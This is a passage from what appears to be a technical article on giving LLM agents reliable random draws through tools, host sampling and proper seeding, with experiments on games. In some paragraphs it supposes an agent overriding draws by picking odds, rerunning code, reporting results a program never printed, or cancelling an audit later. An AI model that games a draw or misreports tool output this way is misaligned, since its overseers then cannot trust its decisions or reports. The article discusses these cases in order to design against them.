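Models from 4B upwards could turn a supplied number into a uniform choice, and models from 8B upwards could turn one into a Gaussian value. The four identical results of 0.23 probably mean that these models received the same numbers and mapped them to the same digits. The uniform test was easy, though, because the right digit is the first decimal of the draw. It also checked only the overall distribution, so it would miss errors that cancelled out. In a plot of Qwen3-32B's choices among four directions with odds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the choices look close to the target. These results are also relevant to the number tool, because the model does the same arithmetic there.

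The host should supply a finished number rather than a seed. When Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and the code of a generator to work through by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right digit 94.3 percent of the time. Its accuracy was below 5 percent for Gaussian values, because the calculation required multiplying very large numbers, which a computer does instantly and without mistakes.

When the prompt supplies the draw, the model sees the number before it has settled anything else. If the model also sets the odds, it can choose odds that produce a particular outcome. With a draw of 0.64 and the rule "A if the number is below the probability of A", any probability above 0.64 produces A. A tool call avoids this weakness. A draw in the prompt is safest when the prompt also fixes the odds and the mapping from numbers to options.

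The other weakness is that the host has to guess how many draws the model will need. If a reply contains two 50/50 decisions and the prompt contains one number, the model may use it for both, and they will then always come out the same way. The absent-minded driver makes the same mistake when he tosses his coin once in the bar. A list of draws, one for each numbered decision, solves this if the builder knows which decisions are coming.

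The host can also put a ready-made choice in the prompt instead of a number. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, did this in a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and uses each horse once. Each round, both players pick a horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins the point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each round, the host picked one of the model's remaining horses at random and told the model that it could use this pick if it wanted to randomize.

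Yang then measured whether each model's moves looked more like following the random picks or ignoring them. With seven horses left, a matching move multiplied the odds in favor of "following" by 4.6, and a non-matching move multiplied them by 0.4. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, largely ignored the picks whatever the prompt said. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the picks more when the prompt explained that random play was an equilibrium, but stopped following them against weak opponents whose habits they could exploit.

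The models were free to ignore the picks, and each pair of models played only ten tournaments. Still, the result shows that models may ignore a random pick that the prompt only suggests. If the agent is supposed to follow the draw, the prompt has to include that instruction.

### Code the model writes itself

Many agents can already run Python, so a builder could let the model write its own sampling code instead of adding a special tool. Gu and colleagues tried this with several Gemini models. The models wrote sensible code, usually a single call to Python's standard random functions, but their choices were still badly biased, apparently because the sandbox started every run from the same seed (see the next section).

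Running the code takes one extra turn, like a tool call, but the model also has to write a new program for each decision. It can get the program wrong in many ways, such as by mistyping a weight or setting the seed itself. It also has more ways to override the draw than in any of the tool designs. It can run the program again, change the weights between runs or report a result the program didn't print, and a second run can look like ordinary debugging.

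The one advantage of code is that it can handle distributions too complicated for a model to map without it. A 4B model that cannot convert a random number into a Gaussian value may still be able to write a line of Python that does. If the same distribution comes up often, the builder can move that line into a fixed tool and keep the benefit without the risks.

### Accepting or rejecting supplied samples

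*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes *verbalized rejection sampling*, an unusual arrangement that splits the randomness between the host and the model. The technique adapts an old statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another.

Suppose an agent should audit a claim with probability 0.25. Ordinary code tosses a fair coin and proposes "audit" or "skip". The sampler accepts every "skip" but only a third of the "audit" proposals, and it asks for a new proposal whenever it rejects one. Out of 600 proposals, about 300 are "skip" and 300 are "audit". It accepts all 300 of the first kind and 100 of the second, so a quarter of the accepted results are "audit", as required. In general, if $P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of the proposals, the sampler accepts a proposal $x$ with probability

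$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In the verbalized version of rejection sampling, the model decides whether to accept each proposed sample. The prompt describes both distributions in words and gives the sample, and the model reasons and answers T or F. Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, collecting 100 accepted samples for each. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of 19.6 percentage points when it sampled directly and 6.0 with verbalized rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points at that sample size. The other three models improved too. Llama's results also depended less on how the prompt stated the odds. Across different wordings, its average error ranged from 12.4 to 25.1 points with direct sampling and from 5.3 to 7.6 with rejection sampling.

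The method helps because half of the proposals need no randomness from the model. It should accept every "skip", and it usually does. It still has to accept "audit" a third of the time, which is the kind of random choice models are bad at. But if it accepts 43 percent of the "audit" proposals instead of 33, the final share of audits is 30 percent instead of 25, so the error shrinks from 10 points to 5.

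The improvement does not come from careful arithmetic. Llama often left $M$ out of its calculation, and when Xiao and colleagues told it to include $M$, the average error rose slightly, from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

Newer models may gain less from this method. In Foster's experiments, reasoning models almost always chose the more likely option. A model that did the same here would never audit anything, because it would reject every "audit" proposal, each of which has less than a one-half chance of being accepted. For target probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, it would accept every proposal and end up at 50 percent. Xiao and colleagues also found smaller gains with more outcomes: the method cut total error by 61 percent for two outcomes but by only 33 percent for six.

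The number of calls depends on how often the model rejects a sample. With exact acceptance, a decision takes $M$ calls on average, which is 1.5 for the audit and at most 2 for any choice between two options. The model has a lot of room to override the draw, because rejecting a sample amounts to a re-roll that the rules allow. A model biased toward skipping can reject every audit, and each rejection looks legitimate on its own.

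Xiao and colleagues intend the method for settings where the model cannot call a tool, not as a replacement for one. But the method requires the host to toss a coin and keep calling the model until it accepts, and a host that can do that can usually draw the action itself.

### Letting the host draw and act

The last design takes the model out of the process as soon as the odds are settled. The model ends its turn with a list of weights instead of an action, and the host draws one and carries it out:

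```
model's final output
  decision_id, total,
  options   list of (action_id, weight)
host
  checks    every action_id is on the allowed list,
            weights pass the same checks as in choose()
  then      draws, selects and carries out one action
  reports   the action and its outcome, on the model's next turn
```

For the audit, the model would send "audit" with a weight of 1 and "skip" with a weight of 3. This takes no extra turn, because the model sends the weights in place of its answer.

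It also asks the model for something it does comparatively well. GPT-4o was far more accurate when it described a distribution than when it sampled from one, as the last section showed. Foster found a similar gap in his matching-pennies game. He read 28 replies written without a tool in the versions with unequal prizes, 16 from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. All 28 worked out the equilibrium odds correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that the equilibrium called for a coin flip, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". A host that asked for odds would not have forced that choice. Foster did not test this version, so it is not known whether the models would have submitted the odds they had calculated.

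With this design, the model cannot override a draw, because the host has acted by the time the model sees the result. The model can still influence the outcome through the odds, for example by giving "audit" a weight of 99 and "skip" a weight of 1. If the builder knows the right odds in advance, the host should store them and ignore any that the model supplies. An agent that keeps working after the decision might undo it, for example by cancelling the audit on its next turn, so the host should block that too.

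Host-executed choice works only if the host can carry out every option by itself. Often the options are open-ended, such as which question to ask a witness or how to answer an offer in a negotiation, and no list of allowed actions exists. The model can sometimes make a list by drafting, say, three complete replies and giving each a weight, and the host then sends one of them. This triples the writing, and it fails when an option is a plan rather than a single step. If the draw selects "investigate the supplier", the model has to investigate over the next ten turns. The host can announce the result but cannot make the model follow it, so the model can override the draw, as it can with the weighted-choice tool.

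The design also cannot be used when the odds depend on a judgement the model makes at a point in the task that the builder did not foresee. An agent reviewing a claim may find halfway through that two explanations fit the evidence, that one looks twice as likely as the other, and that it has time to check only one. The host has no step for collecting weights at that point. A weighted-choice tool works better, since the agent can call it whenever such a decision comes up.

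Sometimes the odds cannot be written as numbers, as when an agent playing a customer should answer "the way a typical customer would", so a tool cannot draw from them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that rejection might help here, because models are often better at judging whether a sample fits a description than at producing one, but they leave the idea for future work.

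## Supplying fresh and independent random values

In every design, the host needs a number that no one can predict and that no other decision has used. Software usually produces such numbers in two steps. The operating system collects *entropy*, data that outsiders cannot guess, such as the exact timing of hardware events. A *pseudorandom generator* then uses a little of that data as its starting value, the *seed*, to calculate a long sequence of random-looking numbers.

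The calculation is deterministic. The generator keeps a *state*, which begins as the seed, and a fixed formula updates it with each draw. A toy generator might multiply the state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, the next states are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Dividing each by 16 gives draws of 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625. Starting from 7 always gives these five draws, and anyone who knows the formula and sees one draw can calculate the rest.

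Real generators have a far larger state. Python's standard `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, whose state is a list of 624 numbers. The same seed still gives the same sequence, and Python's developers promise in the manual that this will remain true in later versions. A seed of 42 gives 0.639427 and then 0.025011. Gu and colleagues put these two numbers in the prompts described in the last section, so they presumably used that seed.

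### When someone gains by predicting the draw

The Mersenne Twister has good statistical properties and would pass a test of frequencies, but other people can predict its output. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, warns that anyone who knows or guesses the seed can work out the whole sequence, and that attackers can easily deduce the generator's state. In matching pennies, an opponent who predicted the values would win every round, even if the agent followed its mapping perfectly.

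A *cryptographic generator* uses formulas designed so that earlier draws don't help anyone predict later ones. A builder needs one whenever someone gains by predicting the draw, such as an opponent in a game, a claimant who hopes to avoid an audit or a shopper waiting for a discount. An ordinary generator would be enough for the absent-minded driver, because nobody is trying to predict his draws.

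In practice, the host may as well use a cryptographic generator for every decision, since a draw takes almost no time compared with a turn of the model. D'Aprano wrote Python's `secrets` module for random values that have to stay secret, and two lines are enough for the number tool:

```
import secrets
draw = secrets.randbelow(1_000_000) / 1_000_000
```

This returns six decimals without the bias caused by taking remainders. The main exception is a simulation or test that someone wants to repeat exactly, which needs a generator with a known seed. An auditor may also want a seed that allows a replay, but anyone who has that seed before the decisions are made can predict them.

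### Sampling code that always started from the same place

In one experiment, Gemini models wrote their own code to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal odds, and each sample came from a separate run. The programs usually set no seed, yet the results became deterministic. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox, the isolated environment that ran the code, fixed the seed each time it started. Because nothing carried over between runs, each program would then have started at the same point in the same sequence. They inferred this from the results and did not check the sandbox itself.

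According to Python's manual, a program that sets no seed gets one from the operating system's random source, or from the clock if there is no such source, so leaving out the seed is not a mistake in itself. The fault was therefore probably in the environment, where someone who reviewed only the model's code would not find it.

Gu and colleagues then told the models to seed the generator differently for each run, for example with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro reliably added the seeding line and sampled correctly. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left it out, and their results stayed biased to varying degrees. Runs at almost the same moment could still favor certain numbers.

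The clock is also a poor seed because an opponent who knows roughly when an agent started can try the possible clock readings until one reproduces the agent's earlier choices. If a model has to write the code itself, a better instruction is to use Python's `SystemRandom`, which takes each value from the operating system and ignores any attempt to set a seed. Gu and colleagues did not test that instruction. A tool that draws values on the host avoids the sandbox.

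### Copied processes, restored snapshots and cached results

The same fault can occur wherever software copies a running program, because the copy includes the generator's state. *Random generator state cloning*, a page in the manual of the Mbed TLS cryptography library, explains that both copies then give the same output until one of them reseeds. This happens even with a cryptographic generator, although its output is hard to predict from outside.

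*Forking*, a common way to copy a program, duplicates a running process so that several workers can share a job. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, does this when it loads training data. The forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed* quotes a warning from PyTorch's documentation that generators from other libraries, such as NumPy, could start with the same seed in every worker, although PyTorch gave each worker a different seed for its own generator. A host that creates a NumPy generator and then forks one worker per agent could give every agent the same draws.

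Cloud services copy programs on a larger scale. Starting a program from nothing is slow, so the service starts it once, saves a *snapshot* of its memory and restores that snapshot whenever it needs another copy. In Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux*, the company reports that this cut the start time of one Python program from about ten seconds to one. It also describes the danger that a snapshot might contain a seed, in which case many requests would receive the same "random" numbers. Cloudflare prevents this in four steps:

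1. Before the program's startup code runs, the service gives the generator a fixed dummy seed and records its state.
2. If the startup code asks the generator for a number, the deployment fails with an error.
3. The service checks that the state has not changed, in case some function slipped past that block.
4. After each restore, the service reseeds the generator before the program handles any requests.

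Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice in *Working with snapshots*. Virtual machines started from one image share whatever the program generated while AWS was building the image, including any entropy it collected. AWS tells developers to generate random values only after a machine has started, and to use cryptographic generators that take their entropy from `/dev/random` or `/dev/urandom`, the files through which Linux supplies random bytes.

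This works only if the operating system detects that it is running in a copy. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit identifier that signals this by changing whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores an earlier state. Linux uses the identifier to reseed its own generator. However, according to the abstract of a FOSDEM talk, *#snapsafety*, generators inside applications can still return identical streams. According to Mbed TLS, an application may also start running before the operating system has reseeded, and reseeding the application's own generator at that moment does not help. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) discusses the identifier alongside another remedy, MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, which wipes sensitive memory when the machine is suspended so that the snapshot contains no generator state.

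An agent builder can avoid most of these problems by running the random-number tool as one long-lived service outside the sandboxes. Forking or restoring a sandbox then does not copy or rewind the generator's state.

A separate service does not help if the host never calls it. Some hosts save time by caching tool results, so if the model repeats a call with the same arguments, the host returns the stored result instead of running the function again. This makes sense for looking up a postal code, but `random_uniform()` has no arguments, so every call after the first looks like a repeat. Recorded results from testing can also get into a live system. Hydari and Iqbal list recorded tool outputs as a way to replay an agent's run. Replay is useful for debugging, but an agent that goes live with it still switched on will reuse old draws.

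The `draw_uniform(decision_id)` tool in the last section stores its draws so that an agent cannot get a new one by asking again. Decision identifiers must therefore be unique across all instances. If two instances both number their decisions from 1 and use the same store, the second instance receives the first one's draws.

### What a repeated draw costs

A faulty tool that gives the absent-minded driver the same number at both junctions has the same effect as his single coin toss in the bar. He drives past both junctions if the number is below 2/3.

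| | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Same draw twice | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the fault affects only a share $s$ of his trips, his expected payoff is

$$(1-s)\cdot\tfrac{4}{3} + s\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{2s}{3},$$

which falls below the 1 he would earn by always continuing once $s$ is more than one half.

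Two instances can also get the same draws by accident, if they choose their seeds from too small a set. A 16-bit seed has 65,536 possible values, which may sound like plenty for 300 instances. But 300 instances form $300 \times 299/2 = 44{,}850$ pairs, and any pair might match. The chance that at least one pair shares a seed is about

$$1 - e^{-44{,}850/65{,}536} \approx 0.50.$$

Those two instances would then receive the same number at every draw. With 32-bit seeds, the chance that any two of 300 instances share a seed drops to about 1 in 96,000. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* recommends 128-bit seeds, and estimates a chance of about $2^{-88}$ that any two of a million streams derived by its method are the same.

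Size does not help if people choose seeds close together. In a simulation with many workers, programmers often add each worker's number to a common root seed. With a root of 1000, ten workers numbered from 0 use the seeds 1000 to 1009. If someone repeats the simulation with a root of 1001, the workers use 1001 to 1010, and nine of the ten repeat a stream from the first run. NumPy avoids this by taking the worker's number and the root seed as separate inputs and scrambling them together.

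A builder can look for duplicates by starting 1,000 instances the way the live system does and comparing the first value each one receives. The comparison should use the generator's full output, such as 128 bits, because draws with only six decimal places would produce at least one match about 39 percent of the time even if nothing was wrong.

### Choices taken from an identifier

Agents can also end up sharing a draw when nobody has given them one. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reasoning models often based a choice on an identifier in the prompt, such as an agent's ID. The models treated the identifier as a number and did simple arithmetic on it. This can work rather like a draw if every agent has its own random ID, but agents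 that see the same ID tend to make the same choice.

In the main experiment, each agent learned from its prompt that it belonged to a group whose members would each decide, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's goal was to minimize the expected value of $(f-q)^2$, where $f$ is the fraction of members who participate and $q$ is a target of 1/3. The prompt contained no instruction to choose randomly. Each group consisted of four separate calls to the same model, and each condition had 64 groups. The conditions differed only in the prompt line that held the identifier.

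Suppose four agents each participate with probability 1/3. If they choose independently, their expected loss is

$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}{4} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.056.$$

If all four copy one draw, everyone participates a third of the time and nobody does otherwise. The expected loss is then

$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac13\right)^2 + \tfrac23\left(0-\tfrac13\right)^2 = \tfrac29 \approx 0.222,$$

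which is four times as large. The factor equals the number of agents, so for 1,000 copies the loss would be 1,000 times the independent value.

When each agent had its own random identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent draws would. When all four agents saw the same identifier, the average participation rate did not change, but 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices at the same rates. The average loss was then 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, between 3.5 and 3.8 times as high as independent choices would have given. Both models would have done better if none of their agents had ever participated. GPT-6 Luna showed a weaker effect, with 33 percent of its groups unanimous.

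Identical prompts alone do not explain this. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39 percent of the time, close to the expected 33 percent. Gemini never participated, which fits the earlier finding that models without a random input tend to pick the more likely option every time.

Giving each agent a different identifier does not always make their choices independent. Many systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so those created at the same time start with the same digits. With four such identifiers from the same millisecond, participation rose to 95 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 93 percent for Gemini, and losses were more than six times the value expected from independent choices. Mixing models may not help much either, although Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same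 answer to the same identifier in 91 to 95 percent of cases, against 53 percent expected by chance.

In one test, each agent was also told to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18 and 40 percent. The identifier's label also mattered. When the prompt presented the shared identifier as belonging to a record rather than to the agent, GPT-6 Sol's share of unanimous groups fell to 59 percent, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each agent saw both its own ID and a shared record ID, the two models mostly used their own, and the losses stayed low.

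An agent that works alone can have a related problem, because someone who knows its rule can predict its choices. In a separate task, the prompt said to choose about 1 percent of customer requests at random for human review. GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 new requests, all of them among the 18 picked out by a rule that Ezaki and colleagues had fixed in advance. A customer who knew the rule and could influence a request's identifier could avoid review. When told to ignore the identifier and every other field, the models stopped sending requests to review instead of choosing them at random.

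These experiments tested single decisions on invented data, without tools, and most used one wording and ran once. Of 89 predictions that Ezaki and colleagues made before collecting data, 21 failed, so a rule seen in one prompt may not carry over to another. The results still justify extending the test of token sampling recommended earlier. Counting choices over many different identifiers could make an agent look well calibrated even if the identifier alone determines each choice. The builder should also send each prompt twice with the same identifiers. For a choice with odds of 1/3, independent answers agree in $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2$, or 56 percent, of pairs, and a much higher figure suggests that something in the prompt determines the answer. The more reliable solution is to supply a draw, which the models in the review task almost always followed.

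### Sharing a draw on purpose

Sometimes several agents should act on the same draw. Suppose an inspection needs two agents at the same server, and there are four servers. If each agent draws a server independently, they meet only a quarter of the time. If they share one draw, they always meet, and an attacker still cannot predict where.

A shared draw can also give agents different jobs. In the group task above, four agents do best when exactly one participates. The loss is then $(1/4-1/3)^2$, or about 0.007, an eighth of the loss with independent draws. The host can number the agents and draw a whole number from 1 to 4, and the agent with that number participates. Numbering the agents does not help without such a rule. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered GPT-6 Sol's agents 1 to 4 but gave no rule, the four participated in 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of groups.

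Engineers already share random values to trace requests through a system. Suppose a request passes through five services, and each records 10 percent of its traffic. If each service draws independently, all five will record only one request in 100,000. If the request carries one random value that every service uses, one request in ten gets a complete record.

The host should offer shared draws through a separate function from `draw_uniform`, so that neither the model nor the builder gets the wrong kind by accident:

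```
draw_shared(group_decision_id)
  one value for one decision of a group;
  every member that asks gets the same value
```

Both functions should take their values from a cryptographic generator on the host, and the builder should choose in advance which function each decision uses. If agents belong to different organizations that do not all trust the same host, they can take the shared value from a public randomness beacon.

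A draw may also need to stay the same over time. In a price experiment, a customer who saw the lower price on Monday should see it again on Friday. The host could store a draw for each customer, but it can also calculate one with a *keyed hash*, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. For a hash $H$ with 256-bit output, the draw is

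$$u = \frac{H(\text{key},\ \text{experiment name and customer ID})}{2^{256}}.$$

The same customer always gets the same $u$ within one experiment. Because the experiment's name is part of the input, a customer who gets the lower price in one experiment is no more likely than anyone else to get it in the next. The key must stay secret if customers could gain by predicting their group, since someone who had it could create accounts until one received the lower price. Even without the key, a customer can open several accounts and keep the one with the best price, so the ID should be hard for customers to replace.

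## Getting the agent to call the tool

An agent that has a random-number tool does not always use it. When Foster stated the odds, the six models he tested called the tool in nearly every decision. He then offered the same tool in a game where the models had to work out the odds themselves. In the most lopsided version of that game, one model called the tool in only 2 percent of its decisions.

### A lopsided game of matching pennies

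Foster took the game from a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. Each cell below gives Row's prize and then Column's. The base prize $u$ was $10, $100 or $1,000.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
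| **Row plays Top** | $ku$, $u$ | $u$, $2u$ |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $u$, $2u$ | $2u$, $u$ |

The multiplier $k$ was 2, 4 or 8. It affects only one prize, the one Row wins when Top meets Left.

Suppose Column plays Left with probability $q$. Row then earns $kuq + u(1-q)$ on average from Top and $uq + 2u(1-q)$ from Bottom. As in ordinary matching pennies, these must be equal in equilibrium, which gives

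$$1 + (k-1)q = 2 - q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Now suppose Row plays Top with probability $p$. Column earns $u(2-p)$ from Left and $u(1+p)$ from Right, and these are equal at $p = 1/2$. The multiplier doesn't appear in Column's prizes, so Row should play Top half the time however large its own prize becomes. Column has to adjust instead, playing Left half the time at $k=2$, a quarter at $k=4$ and an eighth at $k=8$.

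Most people find this hard to believe, because a bigger prize for Top looks like a reason to play Top. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 percent of human subjects chose Top at $k=8$. Foster's models also chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when they reasoned without a tool.

With a base prize of $10 and $k=8$, a Column player who expects Top will always play Right. If Row does always choose Top, Column wins $20 a game instead of the equilibrium average of $15, and Row gets $10 instead of $18.75.

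### How often the models drew

Foster described the game neutrally. He told each model that it was playing once against "another participant" and showed it both players' prizes for every outcome. He gave no odds and no instruction to randomize. He introduced the tool this way: "A random_uniform tool is available if you find it useful." He added that the model could decide whether and how to use it.

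The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model requested a draw, with both roles and all three base prizes combined.

| Model | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.3 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96.2 | 68.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 86.7 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 11.4 | 2.2 |

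At $k=2$, where the game is symmetric and neither action looks better, every model nearly always drew a random number. As Row's prize grew, Haiku and Nemotron kept drawing, but Gemma 4 almost stopped, drawing in 7 percent of decisions over $k=4$ and $k=8$ combined.

Some models may use the tool only as a tie-breaker, when they see no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4's reasoning without the tool is consistent with this. As Row, the model called the choice arbitrary in 41 percent of replies at $k=2$ but only about 1 percent at $k=8$. Haiku's reasoning changed in the same way, from 37 percent to none, yet Haiku kept drawing at every $k$, so a builder can't assume that one model will behave like another.

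### What the missing draws cost

The next table gives the frequency error in the game, averaged over the two roles and three values of $k$. The last two columns estimate how much an opponent could gain from knowing the model's habits, as a percentage of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. For this estimate, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to find the opponent's best fixed action, and measured what that action earned against the other half.

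| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Perfect randomizer | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.2 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.1 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
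| Gemma 4 31B | 18.5 | 19.1 | 1.0 | 24.1% | 11.1% |

With the tool available, an opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Luna is almost the same as the one for Qwen3.8, but its margin of error is about three times as wide because Foster collected a quarter as many replies from Luna.

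With the tool, Gemma 4's frequency error rose slightly, but the opponent's gain fell by more than half. The error rose mainly because Gemma 4 as Column chose Left even less often at $k=4$. The gain fell because of a change at $k=2$. Without the tool, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action came first in the prompt, in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the average was exactly 50 percent, although anyone who knew the listing order could predict every choice. With the tool, Gemma 4 drew at $k=2$ and its choices no longer had this weakness. The frequency error does not reflect this improvement because it averages over listing orders.

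The opponent's gain doesn't always come at the model's expense. At $k=8$, Gemma 4 as Row chose Top 99 percent of the time even with the tool. With a base prize of $10, an opponent who always played Right would earn $19.90 a game instead of $15, and Gemma 4 would get about $10.10 instead of $18.75. Nemotron has the largest figure in the last column, but most of it comes from playing Left too often as Column at $k=8$. An opponent who always played Top would win the large prize more often and earn about $31 instead of $18.75. Nemotron would earn about $17, which is more than its $15 in equilibrium, because the large prize doesn't come out of its winnings.

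### Drawing with the wrong odds

A model that calls the tool can still play badly if it applies the wrong odds. Nemotron as Column drew in 94 percent of its decisions at $k=8$, but it chose Left 30.6 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. The decisions without a draw cannot explain this gap, because even if Nemotron had chosen Left in all of them, it would still have chosen Left in about 26 percent of the decisions with a draw. In the task with stated odds, every Nemotron decision with a draw fitted a correct mapping from draw to choice, so the most likely fault in the game is that it worked out the wrong odds.

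Gemini had a similar problem and also drew too rarely. As Column, it drew in 287 of 360 decisions at $k=4$ and 135 of 360 at $k=8$. If it had applied the equilibrium odds to those draws, it would have chosen Left about 89 times, but it chose Left only 14 times in all 720 decisions. Foster did not report which mappings the models used in the game, so Gemini may have set extreme odds or ignored the numbers it received.

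Foster cautions against crediting the tool with the difference between decisions in which a model drew and those in which it did not, because the model chose when to call. It may have called mostly when it already intended to randomize. His data therefore cannot show how Gemma 4 would have played at $k=8$ if it had been made to draw.

### Working out the odds, then picking one action

Foster read 68 replies that four of the models had written without the tool, all from the versions with $k=4$ or $k=8$. The replies show how models reasoned toward a single action instead of randomizing, which is only indirect evidence of why a model declined a draw. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model found the equilibrium odds and then argued for one action. Haiku as Column did much the same in its 20 replies, though in two of them it wrongly gave its own odds as one half.

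In many replies as Column, the model chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability. If the probabilities were 1/4 for Left and 3/4 for Right, the model took the 3/4 as a reason to play Right every time. Models without a tool make the same mistake when someone tells them the probabilities.

In other replies, models playing Column chose Left, breaking a tie by the total that both players would receive. Gemma 4 assumed that the opponent would respond as well as possible to whatever it chose. With a base prize of $100, Column then gets $100 either way, because the opponent answers Left with Top and Right with Bottom. At $k=4$, Top and Left pay the two players $500 together, while Bottom and Right pay $300, so Left looks better overall. This reasoning is flawed because both players choose at the same time, so the opponent can at most anticipate Column's odds. If Column tossed a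 fair coin, it would average $150 whatever the opponent did.

Gemini usually reasoned about what the opponent would do, but its conclusions in the two roles were incompatible. In eight of its ten replies as Row, it judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. In all ten replies as Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and so chose Right. If two instances of Gemini played each other this way, Row would lose.

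Always picking the same action does as well as randomizing against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, and it is usually the best reply to an opponent with a known habit. Foster also told the models that they would play only once, so a model might reasonably conclude that nobody could learn its habits. A deployed agent can't safely assume this, because an opponent can learn from one instance how the others will play. With reasoning and no tool, two instances of Gemma 4 given the same Row prompt made the same choice at least 99 percent of the time.

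### Earlier evidence from a horse race

Yang had already tried in 2025 to separate the decision to randomize from the ability to do it, by having the host supply the random picks in the horse-racing game described earlier. Against an opponent who picks at random, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet each of the opponent's, so every order of play earns the same on average. Random play by both players is therefore an equilibrium.

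The game was meant to hide this fact. In a small trial, a human player first tried clever plans, such as sacrificing slow horses to use up the opponent's fast ones, and kept losing. The player then began to randomize, using prime numbers as an improvised source of randomness, and the results evened out.

Yang compared three prompts. One gave only the game's rules, and another explained that random play was an equilibrium. The third told the Chinese story behind the game, in which Tian Ji wins by matching his horses cunningly, and encouraged the model to win by clever strategy. With this prompt, even the stronger models sometimes stopped following the random picks. One of them, o4-mini, first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, but decided in later rounds that the best strategy was probably more complicated. Doubao 1.5 Pro followed simple rules, such as playing its fastest horse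 early, under all three prompts.

Newer models have replaced the ones Yang tested, and his measure of randomizing assumed that a model which meant to randomize would still set aside the supplied pick and choose again 40 percent of the time. His results still agree with Foster's on the main point. Several models left the randomness unused even though using it took no skill, and the way the prompt framed the game affected how often they did so.

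### Stating the odds

When the right odds are known, Foster recommends giving them to the model along with the tool. This remedy has the best evidence. Gemma 4 drew in 2 percent of decisions at $k=8$ when the prompt offered the tool without the odds, and in all 4,320 decisions when the prompt used the same paragraph to offer the tool and also stated the odds. Stating the odds also deals with the other failure, since the model no longer has to work them out.

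The task with stated odds, however, had no opponent and no prizes, so a model had no reason to prefer either letter. Nobody has yet tested a model that is told to play Top half the time and also shown a prize of $8,000 for Top. A builder whose agent will see such payoffs should test that case, or leave the payoffs out of the prompt if the agent doesn't need them.

The agent also needs to know which odds to use. For a game with two players and two actions each, ordinary code can solve the two equations above and put the answer in the prompt whenever the payoffs change. Yang's hint that random play was an equilibrium is a weaker version of this fix, and it worked only on the stronger models he tested.

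### Telling the agent to call

Foster offered the tool but never instructed the models to use it. Vendors recommend being much more explicit. OpenAI advises developers to describe in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task, when to use each function and when not to. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when the model should call it. For a pricing agent, a description of `draw_uniform` might read:

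```
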